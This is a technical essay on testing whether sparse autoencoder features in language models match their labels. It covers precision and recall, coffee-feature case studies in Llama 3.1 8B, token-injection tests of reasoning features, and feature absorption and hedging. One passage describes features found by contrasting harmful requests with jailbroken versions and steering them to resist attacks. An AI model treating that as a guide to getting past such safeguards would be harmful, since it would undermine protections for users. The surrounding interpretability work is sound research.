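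Near misses test only the alternatives that somebody has thought of, so the random passages are needed too. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) shows why comparison texts matter. When a rare feature fired on a text, it fired again on 69% of paraphrases of that text, but also on 45% of paraphrases of some other text. A modified method raised the first figure to 75.5% and the second to 50.7%, so the gap between them barely changed.

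The third step is to record the activation on every token, with the token boundaries visible. Ronge and colleagues found that all the coffee features they checked that fired on "cappuccino" did so only on the token "app", so a script that reads only the last token of each word would have recorded no activation. If the analysis then takes the maximum over each passage, the passages in all groups should be about the same length, since a longer one gives the feature more chances to fire by accident.

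The number of firings depends on the threshold. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), which tests SAEs on artificial data with known true features, counts any activation above zero. That is a sensible starting point on real text too, but the count should be repeated at, say, 10%, 25% and 50% of the feature's highest activation on ordinary tokens. *The SuperActivator Mechanism* (2025) found that the most reliable signals of a concept are among the strongest activations, though it suggests that the sparsity penalty may blur the difference between strong and moderate activations in SAEs. Templeton and colleagues report that setting weak activations to zero can improve specificity without harming reconstruction much.

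At each threshold, the results come down to two fractions:

$$\text{precision}=\frac{\text{firings on text with the concept}}{\text{all firings}}$$

$$\text{recall}=\frac{\text{texts with the concept that make the feature fire}}{\text{all texts with the concept}}$$

Low precision means the feature fires on inputs outside its label. Missed firings show up as low recall and need a separate test. When precision is good but recall is low, a common cause is that several features share the concept. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) found that, in image models, groups of features matched annotated bird attributes better than any single feature did.

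Someone has to read the supposed false positives before attributing low precision to the feature. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) used Stack Exchange tags to mark which topics each post contained. A user may discuss Europe in a post but tag it only with "PhD" and "applications", so a feature that correctly fires on Europe appears to be wrong. The paper suggests that this may be why its labelling worked much better with a setting that weighted false positives and false negatives unequally. Bricken and colleagues had the same problem with a feature for DNA sequences. The feature fired on sequences that their formula missed because they were broken up by spaces or punctuation.

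If the remaining false positives have something in common, the last step is to rewrite the label and test it on fresh text, including fresh near misses, because the new label was written to fit the old false positives. Fresh text matters even more if the feature was chosen from thousands of candidates, since the best of them will score well partly by luck. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) makes this point about features chosen for their correlation with a task. It adds that automated label scores measure the quality of the explanation and don't distinguish a genuine feature from a spurious pattern.

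### Why rare concepts make a good feature look better than it is

Take an invented feature that fires on 90% of the passages that contain its concept and on 5% of those that don't. If 1% of passages contain the concept, the share of correct firings is

$$\frac{0.90\times0.01}{0.90\times0.01+0.05\times0.99}\approx 0.154$$

Of 10,000 passages, 100 contain the concept. The feature fires on 90 of those and on 495 of the other 9,900. Only about 15% of its firings are correct, although its statistical specificity (the share of passages without the concept on which it doesn't fire) is 95%.

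A test set with equal numbers of passages with and without the concept hides this problem. On 500 of each, the feature would fire correctly 450 times and wrongly 25 times, for a precision of 95%. Precision is higher only because the concept is fifty times as common in this test set as in ordinary text.

Detection scoring of labels often uses a different mixture, half texts on which the feature fires and half random texts. This can hide off-target firings, depending on how the firing half was chosen. Suppose it holds the invented feature's 500 strongest firings, all of which contain the concept. A scorer that follows the label perfectly gets all 500 right and misjudges only about 25 passages in the random half, nearly all of them off-target firings. The score is 97.5%, which would make the label look excellent. If the firing half is instead a fair sample of all firings, only about 77 of the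 500 contain the concept and the score drops to 55%, barely better than guessing. Readers can therefore learn little about off-target activation from a published score unless it comes with the sampling rule.

Raising the threshold can improve precision. If it reduces the invented feature's firings to 60% of passages with the concept and 0.1% of those without, precision rises to 86%, but the feature misses 40% of the real cases. Establishing a rate as low as 0.1% takes a lot of random text. If a feature doesn't fire on any of 300 random passages, its true rate of false firing could still be as high as 1% (the 95% upper limit). At that rate, if the concept appears in 1% of passages and the feature detects 90% of those, more than half of its firings would be wrong.

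Estimating precision usually takes less work if one runs the model over a large ordinary corpus, draws firings at random and reads them. Two hundred firings give the precision to within about seven percentage points. To see how precision changes with activation strength, one can draw the same number of firings from each activation band, as long as the overall figure weights each band by its share of the corpus's firings. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* recommends reporting those shares next to the examples, because evenly spaced bands make the rare strong firings look typical.

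### What Ronge and colleagues found in Llama 3.1 8B

Ronge and colleagues' activation tests are good practice cases. They can't be used to estimate how often labels are wrong, because the cases were hand-picked from one model. Most of the test texts are also just a single paragraph or a short list of phrases.

Their best-behaved feature, number 9463 in layer 18, is labeled "mentions of coffee and related terms". They wrote four sentences for each of the four grades Claude had used, from quantum fluctuations at the lowest grade to a man sipping a cappuccino at the highest. The maximum and average activations both rose with each grade. The feature also fired on coffee terms in German and Japanese. Some of the sentences name drinks such as macchiato without using the word "coffee", so spelling alone can't explain the result. For this feature, the label and the dictionary both look sound.

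Ronge and colleagues' test is weaker than the original in that it can't show what else makes the feature fire. In the original, Claude graded texts on which a feature had already fired, which gives precision. Ronge and colleagues started from texts written to fit the grades and measured the feature's response. Their sixteen sentences contain no lookalike such as "coffin". Their average also leaves out tokens with no activation, so it doesn't show how many tokens the feature fired on. Grading a few hundred random firings from ordinary text would show whether it fires on anything else.

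Feature 30028 in layer 29 is labelled "references to coffee", and it fires on "coffeeshop" and on "coffin". It did not fire on the coffee terms in a paragraph about espresso that also contains the word "coffee", apparently because Llama's vocabulary has a single token for "coffee", while the piece "coff" appears only when the tokenizer splits a word. The label is the more likely fault, since "words containing the piece 'coff'" would fit all these results. The automatic labeller can produce such a description, since it labelled a feature in layer 1 "words and phrases related to coffee and coffins". Testing other words that split in the same way, such as misspellings of "coffee", would settle the question. If the feature fires on all of them, the label needs rewriting, but if it fires only on the coffee words and "coffin", the dictionary has merged two words.

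The "Morocco" feature in layer 18 (number 6893) is harder to diagnose. It fires on "Morocco" but also on the letters "mor" in words such as "morsel" and "morals". Ronge and colleagues conclude that it represents the letters. However, their test paragraph never discusses Morocco without naming it, so a feature that combined the country with the letters would have produced the same result. Testing the feature on sentences about Rabat or Casablanca would distinguish the two possibilities. The label would be at fault if the feature didn't fire on them, and the dictionary would be if it did. The steering results don't settle the question, because steering with this feature produced "Morocco" after one prompt and "morning" after another.

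Feature 7546 in layer 18, labeled "references to drinks, particularly wine and coffee", fires on words that follow "cup of" or "drank". It fires on "cup of poison" but not on "coffee" alone. The label seems to describe the words that usually appear in these contexts rather than the contexts themselves. "Something that somebody drinks" might be a better label, which could be tested with "a cup of flour" and "she sipped the poison". If the feature fires on the first but not the second, it responds to the words "cup of" and has little to do with drinking. Testing single words is a little unfair to any feature of this kind, because an isolated word gives the model no context.

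A feature in layer 17 depends on context in a way that does fit its label, "topics related to coffee, including its origins, effects, and cultural significance". It fires on "Africa" in "coffee from Africa" but not in "zebras from Africa". The phrases differ only in their first word, so the shared words "from Africa" can't explain the difference. Every such test should include a pair like this.

Layer 18 has five features whose labels mention coffee. Ronge and colleagues wrote ten terms to fit each label and measured how all five features responded to all fifty terms. They scaled each feature by its own maximum, scaled again within each list of terms, and added up the results. If the labels distinguish the features, the highest number in each column should be on the diagonal, shown here in bold.

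| Feature | Terms for 7546 | Terms for 9463 | Terms for 15276 | Terms for 17350 | Terms for 28590 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7546, drinks, particularly wine and coffee | **0.48** | 0 | 1.12 | 0.15 | 0.33 |
| 9463, coffee and related terms | 1.89 | **2.02** | 1.45 | 2.5 | 4.16 |
| 15276, coffee-related experiences | 3.38 | 1.81 | **0.86** | 2.43 | 2.68 |
| 17350, cafés and coffee culture | 2.58 | 1.15 | 1.81 | **4.18** | 3.35 |
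| 28590, coffee's cultural significance | 0 | 1.69 | 0.33 | 0.96 | **1.09** |

Only two of the five columns, those for 9463 and 17350, peak on the diagonal. If the peaks fell at random, two or more would land there about 26% of the time, so this result is not clear evidence that the labels can distinguish the features.

This is partly due to the terms. The list for "cultural significance" includes "Coffee as ritual", "Coffee as community" and "Coffeehouse intellectualism", so the feature for mentions of coffee naturally responds most to it. Most of the terms lack the phrases that feature 7546 needs, which would explain its low numbers almost everywhere. Vague labels are the first explanation to consider, but the dictionary may also have split one concept into near-duplicates. One could test this by collecting ordinary passages on which exactly one of the five features fires, showing a reader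 some examples for each feature, and asking the reader to sort the rest. If the reader can sort them, the features differ and need better labels. If not, or if such passages hardly exist, the dictionary contains duplicates.

Ronge and colleagues list six features that fire on more than 90% of all tokens. One in layer 15, labelled as references to climate change, fires on 96.67%. With about 50 of 32,768 features active at a time, the average feature fires on roughly 0.15% of tokens. The fault is more likely to be in the dictionary here, because no short label could be both true of nearly every token and useful. The feature may be serving as something close to a constant. The label could still describe the strongest firings, and reading a sample of those would show whether it is accurate above some activation threshold. *The SuperActivator Mechanism* removes units that are active on nearly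 all samples before testing any as concept detectors, which is a sensible filter for a search.

Some features reach their highest activation on the start-of-text token, the special token that opens every input. For these features, the peak can be orders of magnitude above any activation on normal text. A layer 20 feature labelled "monetary values and financial information" reaches 156.0 there. The model's activations on this token are often abnormally large, so the fault may lie in neither the label nor the dictionary. If the count is repeated without the token and the remaining firings are about money, the label stands. Steering this feature mostly had effects that fitted its label, which also supports the label. If the token is kept, a threshold of half the maximum would be 78, and the feature could seem not to fire on any sum of money in the test.

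## Testing whether a few words set the feature off

Near misses are fairly easy to write for a label such as "coffee", which names something a reader can point to in a text. They are harder to write when the label names a behaviour, such as deception or backtracking (dropping one line of thought and trying another). Such behaviours usually come with their own vocabulary, and a feature that responds only to that vocabulary can be mistaken for one that tracks the behaviour. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, built a two-stage test for this problem. Their procedure is worth copying, with a few added controls.

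Researchers usually find features for a behaviour by running the model on two collections of text, one with the behaviour and one without, and picking the features that fire much more on the first. But the collections also differ in many other ways. Text in which a model reasons step by step uses "wait", "but" and "let me" far more often than ordinary web text does, so a feature for the word "wait" will also fire much more on the reasoning text.

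The accidental difference between two sets of prompts can also be a token's position. In *Measuring Semantic Abstractness of SAE Features via Nonlocality*, Lin, Sondhi and Qi (2026) re-examined 25 features that an earlier method had picked by comparing plain harmful requests with the same requests inside a jailbreak. Twenty-one of them fired almost only on the first token of the plain request, so they marked the start of the input rather than its harmfulness. Steering with those 21 still raised the share of attacks the model resisted from 51% to 91%, while steering with the other four had almost no effect. A feature can therefore be very useful for controlling a model without representing what its selection method suggests.

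### Inserting the words into ordinary text

Ma and colleagues set three criteria for a genuine reasoning feature. It must fire reliably on reasoning and much less on other text. It must not fire on other text merely because of phrases such as "therefore". And it must keep firing when somebody rewords the reasoning.

They used the first criterion to choose candidates. The reasoning text came from two collections, one of hard mathematics problems and one of general questions, both with written-out reasoning. The ordinary text came from the Pile. They took 1,000 passages of up to 64 tokens from each source, recorded every feature's highest activation in each passage, and computed Cohen's *d*:

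$$d=\frac{\bar a_{R}-\bar a_{N}}{s_{pooled}}$$

Here $\bar a_R$ and $\bar a_N$ are the average activations on reasoning and ordinary passages, and $s_{pooled}$ is the typical spread within a group. They kept the 100 features with the highest *d* for each of the 14 combinations of model, layer and reasoning collection in the main experiments.

The average *d* of these top 100 showed a modest separation, ranging from 0.68 to 1.04. In one combination, they also ranked features by AUC, and the resulting top 100 had a mean AUC of 0.667. On average, these features therefore activated more strongly on a reasoning passage than on an ordinary one only about two times in three. Many candidates met even the first criterion only weakly. The short passages may also have favoured features for opening phrases, since in 64 tokens a writer often does little more than announce what comes next.

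Ma and colleagues next used token injection. For each candidate, they found the single tokens, and the pairs and triples of adjacent tokens, on which it fired most strongly in the reasoning text. They then inserted three tokens, two pairs or one triple into ordinary passages. They tried eight methods, such as putting the tokens at the front, scattering them, or replacing existing words with them. For each method they computed *d* again, between 500 passages with the insertions and 500 without, and they classified the feature by the method with the largest effect. The last column pools the 14 main combinations, so a feature selected using both reasoning collections counts twice.

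| Class | Effect of the inserted tokens | Candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Token-driven | *d* of 0.8 or more, p < 0.01 | 614 (44%) |
| Partially token-driven | *d* from 0.5 to 0.8, p < 0.01 | 167 (12%) |
| Weakly token-driven | *d* from 0.2 to 0.5, p < 0.05 | 255 (18%) |
| Context-dependent | *d* below 0.2, or p of 0.05 or more | 364 (26%) |

Depending on the combination, between 45% and 90% of the candidates fell into the first three classes. Including the "weakly token-driven" class makes this range look a little worse than it is. A *d* of 0.2 means that a passage with the insertions activates the feature more strongly than one without them only about 56% of the time, if the activations follow a bell curve.

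Across the 14 combinations, inserting a few tokens into a 64-token passage shifted the candidate features' activations by a mean *d* of 0.97, about as much as the 0.89 between real reasoning and ordinary text. The match was less close in the combination with the most context-dependent features. Insertion raised their mean activation from 417 to 550, nearly the 558 of real reasoning, but raised the median only from 26 to 69, compared with 144 for real reasoning. A few features with very large activations probably account for most of the apparent match.

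Taking the best result from eight methods adds little risk of a false positive here. With 500 passages in each group, a feature that doesn't respond at all would reach a *d* of 0.2 by chance less than 1% of the time, even with eight attempts. The choice of comparison is a bigger problem. Inserting any three words can disrupt a sentence and shift later tokens, and a feature may respond to the disruption or to the change in position. In one combination, putting the tokens at the front was the most effective method for 70% of the features, and the jailbreak features above show how strongly position can matter. A better test would also insert random words of similar frequency in the same places and measure how much more the feature's own top tokens activate it.

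Inserted words can also change what a passage means. "Wait, but" suggests that a correction is coming, and representing that correction would help a model predict the next word, so even a real backtracking feature might rise a little. It helps to record the activation on the tokens after the insertion, not just the highest activation in the passage. If the feature fires on "wait" and is inactive on the next token, it is probably a word detector. If it stays active until the text has clearly moved on without correcting anything, it is less clear whether the feature detects words or backtracking.

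### Searching for counterexamples

In a second stage, the language model Gemini 3 Pro tried to show that each context-dependent feature detected something other than reasoning. It received the feature's top tokens and some passages on which the feature fired strongly, with the activation on each token, and proposed a pattern that the feature might be detecting. It then wrote five passages that fitted the pattern but contained no reasoning, and five paraphrases of the original reasoning that kept the meaning but avoided the pattern.

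The thresholds depended on the feature's highest activation on the original reasoning passages. A passage without reasoning counted as a false positive if it reached more than half of that maximum. A paraphrase counted as a false negative if it stayed below 5% of the maximum. The search stopped once it had found three of each, or after ten rounds. Gemini then classified the feature as genuine or not, based on all the evidence.

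Ma and colleagues ran this search on 248 features, up to 20 from each combination, and none passed. Gemini rejected 236 of them with high confidence. None of a further 117 features from three other models passed either. The searches averaged 2.4 rounds, and three reached the limit of ten, according to an appendix that gives the number of searches as 153 instead of 248.

Some of the printed counterexamples are convincing, such as those showing that one feature in Gemma 3 4B follows a style of writing. The feature fired on first-person plans in the reasoning text, and Gemini generated the hypothesis that it was detecting "I" together with words such as "first", "next", "effectively" and "thoroughly". The feature also fired on a passage about someone stocking a break room with coffee beans, but not on a paraphrased calculation of how many stickers Jane has left after giving away 4 of her 7.

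Other counterexamples are weaker. One supposed false positive begins "First, I need to determine if the car tires are properly inflated" and then describes looking up the recommended pressure. This is arguably reasoning about a practical problem, and if so, the feature fired correctly. For another feature, the original passages contained planning for how to answer a question, but one paraphrase only states that context helps AI systems interpret what users want. Even a perfect detector of planning would not fire on that paraphrase, because it contains no planning. Before counting such texts against a feature, people who haven't seen the activations should judge whether each one contains the behaviour.

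Lin and colleagues added two controls to the paraphrase test that don't need human readers. For each passage on which a feature fires, they measured the activation on a paraphrase, on the same tokens in shuffled order, and on an unrelated prompt. The share of activation that survives the paraphrase is

$$R_{para}=\frac{z_{para}-z_{base}}{z_{orig}-z_{base}}$$

where $z_{orig}$ is the activation on the original and $z_{base}$ the activation on the unrelated prompt. They computed the same share for the shuffled text and subtracted its median from the paraphrase's median. A positive result means that the feature survives a change of words better than the loss of word order. The unrelated prompt corrects for features that are partly active on everything, and the shuffled text shows how much of the response the tokens can produce on their own.

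### Why sparsity might favour cue words

Ma and colleagues also give a theoretical reason why an SAE might learn the cue and lose the rest. They write the activation for a piece of reasoning as

$$\mathbf{h}=a\,\mathbf{v}_1+b\,\mathbf{g}$$

The direction $\mathbf{v}_1$ stands for a cue, such as "wait", that is the same every time. The random vector $\mathbf{g}$ stands for everything that varies from one piece of reasoning to the next, and it is spread evenly over $k-1$ other directions. The sparsity penalty, with weight $\lambda$, shrinks every component by $\lambda/2$ and removes any component smaller than that. The cue is one large component, so it loses a little and survives. The varied content consists of many small components, and most of them can fall below the cut. The theorem limits how much of the content's squared size survives, on average:

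$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\mathbf{z}_{2:k}\|^2\le b^2\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;\frac{e^{-u^2/2}}{u},\qquad u=\frac{\lambda\sqrt{k-1}}{2b}$$

Here $\mathbf{z}_{2:k}$ is the SAE's code for the varied part. If the cue and the content are equally strong ($a=b=1$) and $\lambda=0.4$, the cue keeps 64% of its squared size. The content keeps about half of its squared size when spread over 4 directions, but only about 1% when spread over 100.

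The theorem assumes a perfect dictionary, whose directions are at right angles and match the true ones exactly, and it doesn't model how an SAE learns. It also assumes that the cue is the only stable part of reasoning, which is the point in dispute. If the model had a fixed direction for "I am revising my answer", it would behave just like $\mathbf{v}_1$, and the SAE would keep it. So the theorem shows how an SAE could capture cue words instead of reasoning if reasoning has no fixed direction, but it can't show that reasoning lacks one. Ma and colleagues describe the theorem's value as motivational.

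### How much a failed search proves

If the search passed every genuine feature, finding none among 248 would mean that at most about 1.2% of such features are genuine (the 95% upper limit, treating the features as independent). If it passes only a fraction $s$ of genuine features, the limit becomes $1.2\%/s$, which is 2.4% when $s$ is one half. When $s$ is near zero, the result puts no useful limit on the share of genuine features.

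The value of $s$ could be low. Suppose a feature gives the right answer on 90% of the difficult passages that the language model writes. Ten rounds produce 50 candidate false positives, and the chance that at least three of them fool the feature is about 89%. The feature would very probably fail the test, although most people would call it a good detector. A language model that learns from its earlier attempts would fool the feature even more often.

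Running the same search on features known to be sound, as positive controls, gives an estimate of $s$. If ten such features all survived, the 95% lower confidence limit on $s$ would be 74%. Features that have already passed tests on varied wording are good controls, such as the "code error" feature that Templeton and colleagues checked against several kinds of bugs and near misses. Human judgments can also take the place of a feature. Readers score each passage for how clearly it shows the behaviour, and the language model tries to find counterexamples to their scores. If it "refutes" careful readers as easily as it refutes features, the passages or the thresholds are at fault.

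*Beyond Token Scale* (2026) comes closest to a positive control. It tests features for five kinds of reasoning on passages with the telltale words removed, and on passages that have the words but not the reasoning. An SAE trained on averages over chunks of text, instead of on single tokens, had a backtracking feature that still detected 66% of the passages without words such as "wait". The two token-level SAEs detected under 5%. So a feature can do fairly well without the cue words, and ordinary SAEs' poor results aren't simply due to an impossible test. But these were fixed passages, and a language model searching for this feature's weak points might still find three of them within ten rounds.

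A feature that fails the search can still be useful. A researcher could treat a feature that fires on "wait" as a sign that the model is probably about to revise its answer, as long as the model keeps using the word. Ma and colleagues say that their results don't rule out features that respond to both a cue and the reasoning itself, or reasoning that is spread over many features. Their evidence counts against the stronger claim that one of these features represents reasoning on its own.

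Lin and colleagues measure how strongly each of the preceding 128 tokens influences a feature's activation, and compute the entropy of that influence. The entropy is 0 bits if one token has all the influence and 7 bits if all 128 have equal influence. A feature for epistemic hedging scored 5.0 bits, and a feature for the name "Robert" scored near the bottom of the scale. When Lin and colleagues repeated the injection test and randomly paired context-dependent features with token-driven ones, the context-dependent feature scored higher in 73–84% of pairs. However, the two groups' averages differed by only 0.3 to 0.5 bits, so the score is better for choosing which features to test first than for judging any single feature. A high score also shows only that a feature uses context, which a feature for formal prose would do too.

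### The case for reasoning features

The main defence comes from *I Have Covered All the Bases Here* (Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues, 2026), which first circulated in 2025, before the results of Ma and colleagues. Galichin and colleagues studied a version of Llama 3.1 8B that had learned to reason from the outputs of a larger model, DeepSeek-R1. They listed ten words that mark reasoning and scored each feature by how much of its activation fell on or near those words, with a penalty for features that responded to only a few of them. From the 200 highest-scoring features, they picked 46 by hand that seemed to track uncertainty, exploration or reflection.

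They offer two other kinds of evidence. Steering with seven of the ten features they tested most fully made the model reason longer and score higher. The best one raised the score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, from 53.3% to 66.7%, or four more problems out of 30. None of the 46 features appeared in an SAE trained on the base model, but over half appeared once the SAE was trained on both the reasoning model and reasoning text.

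This evidence shows that the features are related to how the model reasons, but all of it is also compatible with features for words that are common in reasoning. The selection started from such words. A model that learns to write "wait" during fine-tuning may well learn a feature for "wait" at the same time. Steering towards the word can make the model check its work, which can raise its score. Lin and colleagues found that on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, steering with one feature chosen by Galichin and colleagues' method raised accuracy from 86.5% to 90.4%, but steering with a random fifth of the dictionary raised it to 90.1%. The two interventions are too different in form to compare cleanly, but a gain of that size evidently doesn't require a reasoning feature.

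Ma and colleagues used the same SAE in two of their combinations, where 77% and 59% of the candidates responded to inserted tokens. But they chose those candidates by Cohen's *d*, so they didn't test the list of 46 itself. Running the injection test on those 46, with random words as a control, would be a much more direct check.

Other researchers still treat such features as signs of reasoning. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) cites Galichin and colleagues' score as direct evidence that sparse features can expose reasoning mechanisms. *Thinking vs. NoThinking* (2026) analyses the tokens that activate features most, and treats one feature as a proxy for exploratory reasoning and self-correction. That kind of analysis can't show whether a feature responds to the behaviour or only to the words that usually accompany it.

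*Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors and Where to Find Them* (2025) has more impressive evidence from steering. On a set of competition problems, steering a small DeepSeek model along directions found with an SAE cut its reflection steps from about 91 to 34 and its backtracking steps from about 36 to 6. These directions clearly affect the behaviour. But the intervention was at the model's last layer, right before it outputs the next word, so it may have worked by making words such as "wait" less likely. One could test this by blocking those words directly, without changing the activations, and seeing whether backtracking falls by as much.

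## Testing whether the feature stays silent when it should fire

Missed firings are harder to find than false ones because they produce no activations to examine. The tester has to supply texts that contain the concept and then work out why the feature didn't fire on some of them. Missed firings matter most when people rely on the feature to warn them of something, such as deception.

There are three likely reasons a feature stays silent on texts that contain the concept in its label. The model may not represent the concept on those texts, it may represent it with a different feature, or the label may be broader than what the feature detects, as when a feature for "under someone's belt" is labeled "belt".

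A probe can show whether the concept is in the activations, as long as it is scored only on the texts where the feature is silent. Suppose a "coffee" feature fires on 70 of 100 passages about coffee, and a probe wrongly flags 1% of passages about other things. If the probe detects coffee in 28 of the 30 silent passages, the model has the information there. If it detects coffee in only 2, the model probably didn't represent coffee at that layer and on those tokens, and the feature isn't at fault.

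When the probe succeeds, the next step is to see which features carry the concept on the silent texts. In the notation used for the SAE earlier, feature *i* supplies this share of the probe's signal:

$$s_i=\frac{f_i(\mathbf{x})\,(\mathbf{d}_i\cdot\mathbf{p})}{\mathbf{x}\cdot\mathbf{p}}$$

Here $\mathbf{p}$ is the probe's direction. One large share suggests a single feature has taken over the concept, while several moderate shares suggest the SAE has split it among them. If the shares sum to much less than 1, the rest of the signal is in the SAE's constant term or its reconstruction error, and adding more features won't recover it.

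### Splitting: several features share one concept

Larger SAEs tend to divide general concepts into specific ones. A mathematics feature in a small SAE may correspond to separate algebra and geometry features in a large one. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found a simple case in Gemma Scope, Google's public collection of SAEs for Gemma 2. In one of these SAEs, one feature fires on tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and another on tokens that start with a capital "L". If the lowercase feature were labelled "starts with L", it would seem to miss every token that starts with a capital "L".

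They detect splitting with a *k*-sparse probe, a logistic regression that can use only *k* features. They measure its quality by F1, which combines precision and recall:

$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

They count a concept as split if allowing one more feature raises F1 by more than 0.03. For the letter L, the second feature added about 0.08, and each later one added less than 0.01. *Tree SAE* (2026) uses the same 0.03 threshold, and counts a feature as representing a letter if its F1 is above 0.4. The 0.4 cutoff is low, since a feature with perfect precision reaches it while missing three-quarters of the words.

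Splitting can be handled by treating the features as a group that fires whenever any member does. The group needs its own test on fresh texts, because adding a feature never lowers recall but may lower precision. If the group detects nearly everything the probe does, the dictionary has the concept, and the only fault was that the single feature's label was too broad.

### Absorption: a specific feature replaces a general one

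Absorption is harder to notice because the gaps look arbitrary. A "starts with L" feature may fire on "lamp", "letter" and "lunar" but stay silent on "lion", because a feature for "lion" already encodes that the word starts with L.

Chanin and colleagues show why training favours this. Let $\mathbf{u}$ be the model's direction for "starts with L" and $\mathbf{v}$ its direction for "lion", both of length 1 and at right angles. On the word "lion", the activation is $\mathbf{u}+\mathbf{v}$. A number $\delta$ between 0 and 1 sets the degree of absorption:

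| Feature | Encoder | Decoder |
|---|---|---|
| "starts with L" | $\mathbf{u}-\delta\mathbf{v}$ | $\mathbf{u}$ |
| "lion" | $\mathbf{v}$ | $\mathbf{v}+\delta\mathbf{u}$ |

On "lion", the letter feature fires at $1-\delta$ and the lion feature at 1. The SAE rebuilds the activation as

$$(1-\delta)\,\mathbf{u}+(\mathbf{v}+\delta\mathbf{u})=\mathbf{u}+\mathbf{v}$$

The reconstruction is perfect for every $\delta$, but the total activity is $2-\delta$, so the sparsity penalty is smallest when the letter feature is completely silent. The penalty in *Scaling Monosemanticity* also depends on the length of the decoder direction. It falls from 2 to about 1.41 instead of to 1, so training still favours absorption.

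The silence need not be total. When the strength of the general concept varied in a small synthetic test, the general feature sometimes fired weakly:

| General concept | Specific concept | General feature fires at | Specific feature fires at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 1.27 |
| 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 1.27 |
| 0.75 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.26 |

A tester who sets the threshold at half the maximum would record all three lower rows as silence. Checking the activations below the threshold therefore comes before searching for a missing feature.

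The clearest real case is in an SAE for layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B. Its "starts with S" feature had an F1 of 0.81 but didn't fire on "short", where a feature for the word "short" fired instead. The "short" feature's decoder direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe for S (1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle), about a fifth of the main feature's. But the "short" feature fired about five times as strongly as the main feature usually does, so it added about as much of the S direction. Setting it to zero sharply reduced the model's preference for the letter S. When Chanin and colleagues removed the S component from the feature's direction before setting it to zero, there was no significant effect, so the model was using that component.

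### Counting absorption

Chanin and colleagues turned this case into a measurement in five steps:

1. Train a probe on the model's activations to recognise each first letter.
2. Use *k*-sparse probes to find the main feature for the letter, along with any features it has split into.
3. Collect the words that the probe classifies correctly but on which all these features are silent.
4. For each of those words, estimate how much setting each active feature to zero would hurt the model's answer. The measure is the score the model gives the correct letter, before conversion to a probability, minus its average score for the other letters.
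5. Count the word as absorbed if the feature with the largest effect leads the next by at least 1.0 and has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe.

The absorption rate is the number of absorbed words divided by the number the probe classified correctly. "A is for Absorption" reports absorption in every SAE tested, including hundreds from Gemma Scope and some trained for the paper on Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2 0.5B. Wider and sparser SAEs had more absorption, and the affected letters varied widely between SAEs.

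In *Does the standard SAE feature-absorption metric over-report?*, Jakub Dvořák (2026) repeated the first-letter test on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, using SAEs with 16,000 features. The mean absorption rate was 3.2%, and the rate fell from 12.7% at an L0 of 22 to 1.0% at an L0 of 445. Even at these low rates, absorption can cause a large share of a feature's misses. If a feature misses 10% of the words it should fire on and absorption affects 3%, absorption accounts for nearly a third of the misses.

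The five-step count probably underestimates absorption, as its designers acknowledge. It misses cases where several features absorb a concept together or the main feature fires weakly. It also doesn't work beyond layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because by then the model has moved the letter information to the position where it gives its answer. Replacing step 4 with the share $s_i$ of the probe's signal lets the count work at any layer and for concepts that the model can't easily answer questions about. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses this version for first letters and wider families of concepts. It counts a case as full absorption if the main features are silent and one other feature supplies at least 40% of the signal.

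Dvořák tested whether the two versions agree on tasks other than spelling. SAEBench, the standard collection of SAE benchmarks, uses the version based on the probe's signal. When the task was to tell whether a word is capitalised, that version found a dominant substitute feature on 12% of 130 tokens, compared with 3% when a random direction replaced the probe's. The version that sets features to zero found none on 727 tokens in Gemma 2 2B and none on 273 in the larger Gemma 2 9B. The larger model answered the capitalisation question correctly 91% of the time, and the same method detected absorption for spelling at the same layer, so neither the model's ability nor the choice of layer explains why the method found none.

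Dvořák concludes that the SAEBench version over-reports absorption when several features share a concept. That is plausible, but the evidence is limited. The 12% is about 16 tokens from one property and one family of SAEs, and the two versions ran on different numbers of tokens. The zero may also be partly due to a strict method that ignores shared absorption. Chanin's audit of SAEBench doesn't resolve the question, because Chanin excluded absorption on the grounds that the metric diagnoses one specific failure and isn't a general measure of quality. For a diagnosis, the share of the probe's signal is a good way to find candidate features, with a random direction as a control. Setting the candidates to zero then shows whether the model uses them.

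Adding the absorbing features to the group fixes the misses they cause, but only one word at a time. The "lion" feature restores just "lion", so a general concept with many absorbed members needs many added features. When a public collection offers several SAEs, it is often easier to choose a narrower one or one with a higher L0.

### Hedging: the SAE is too narrow

A narrower SAE reduces absorption, but Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) show in *Feature Hedging* that when an SAE has no room for a concept, it mixes part of that concept into the features it does have. In their simplest example, the SAE has one feature for both a parent concept and a child concept that occurs only with the parent. The parent appears alone in 30% of activations and with the child in 10%. A feature that points exactly along the parent leaves an average squared error of 0.10. The direction with the lowest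 error combines one part parent with about 0.3 parts child, and leaves an error of 0.07. Training therefore favours the mixture, and a stronger sparsity penalty doesn't prevent it.

Hedging causes silence when two concepts rarely occur together, because the feature for one then gets a negative component of the one the autoencoder is missing. A feature for French poetry might contain a small negative component of Harry Potter, and so stay silent on a French poem about Harry Potter. One can test for this by keeping the concept fixed and changing the context. If the feature fires on French poems about rivers, wars and cats but not on one about Harry Potter, the Harry Potter content is suppressing it.

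The weights help distinguish hedging from absorption. Absorption puts a negative component of the specific concept into the general feature's encoder and leaves its decoder unchanged, whereas hedging changes both in the same way. The comparison requires a direction for the other concept, which can come from a probe or a wider SAE. Asymmetry between the encoder and decoder can have other causes, so it suggests absorption but doesn't prove it.

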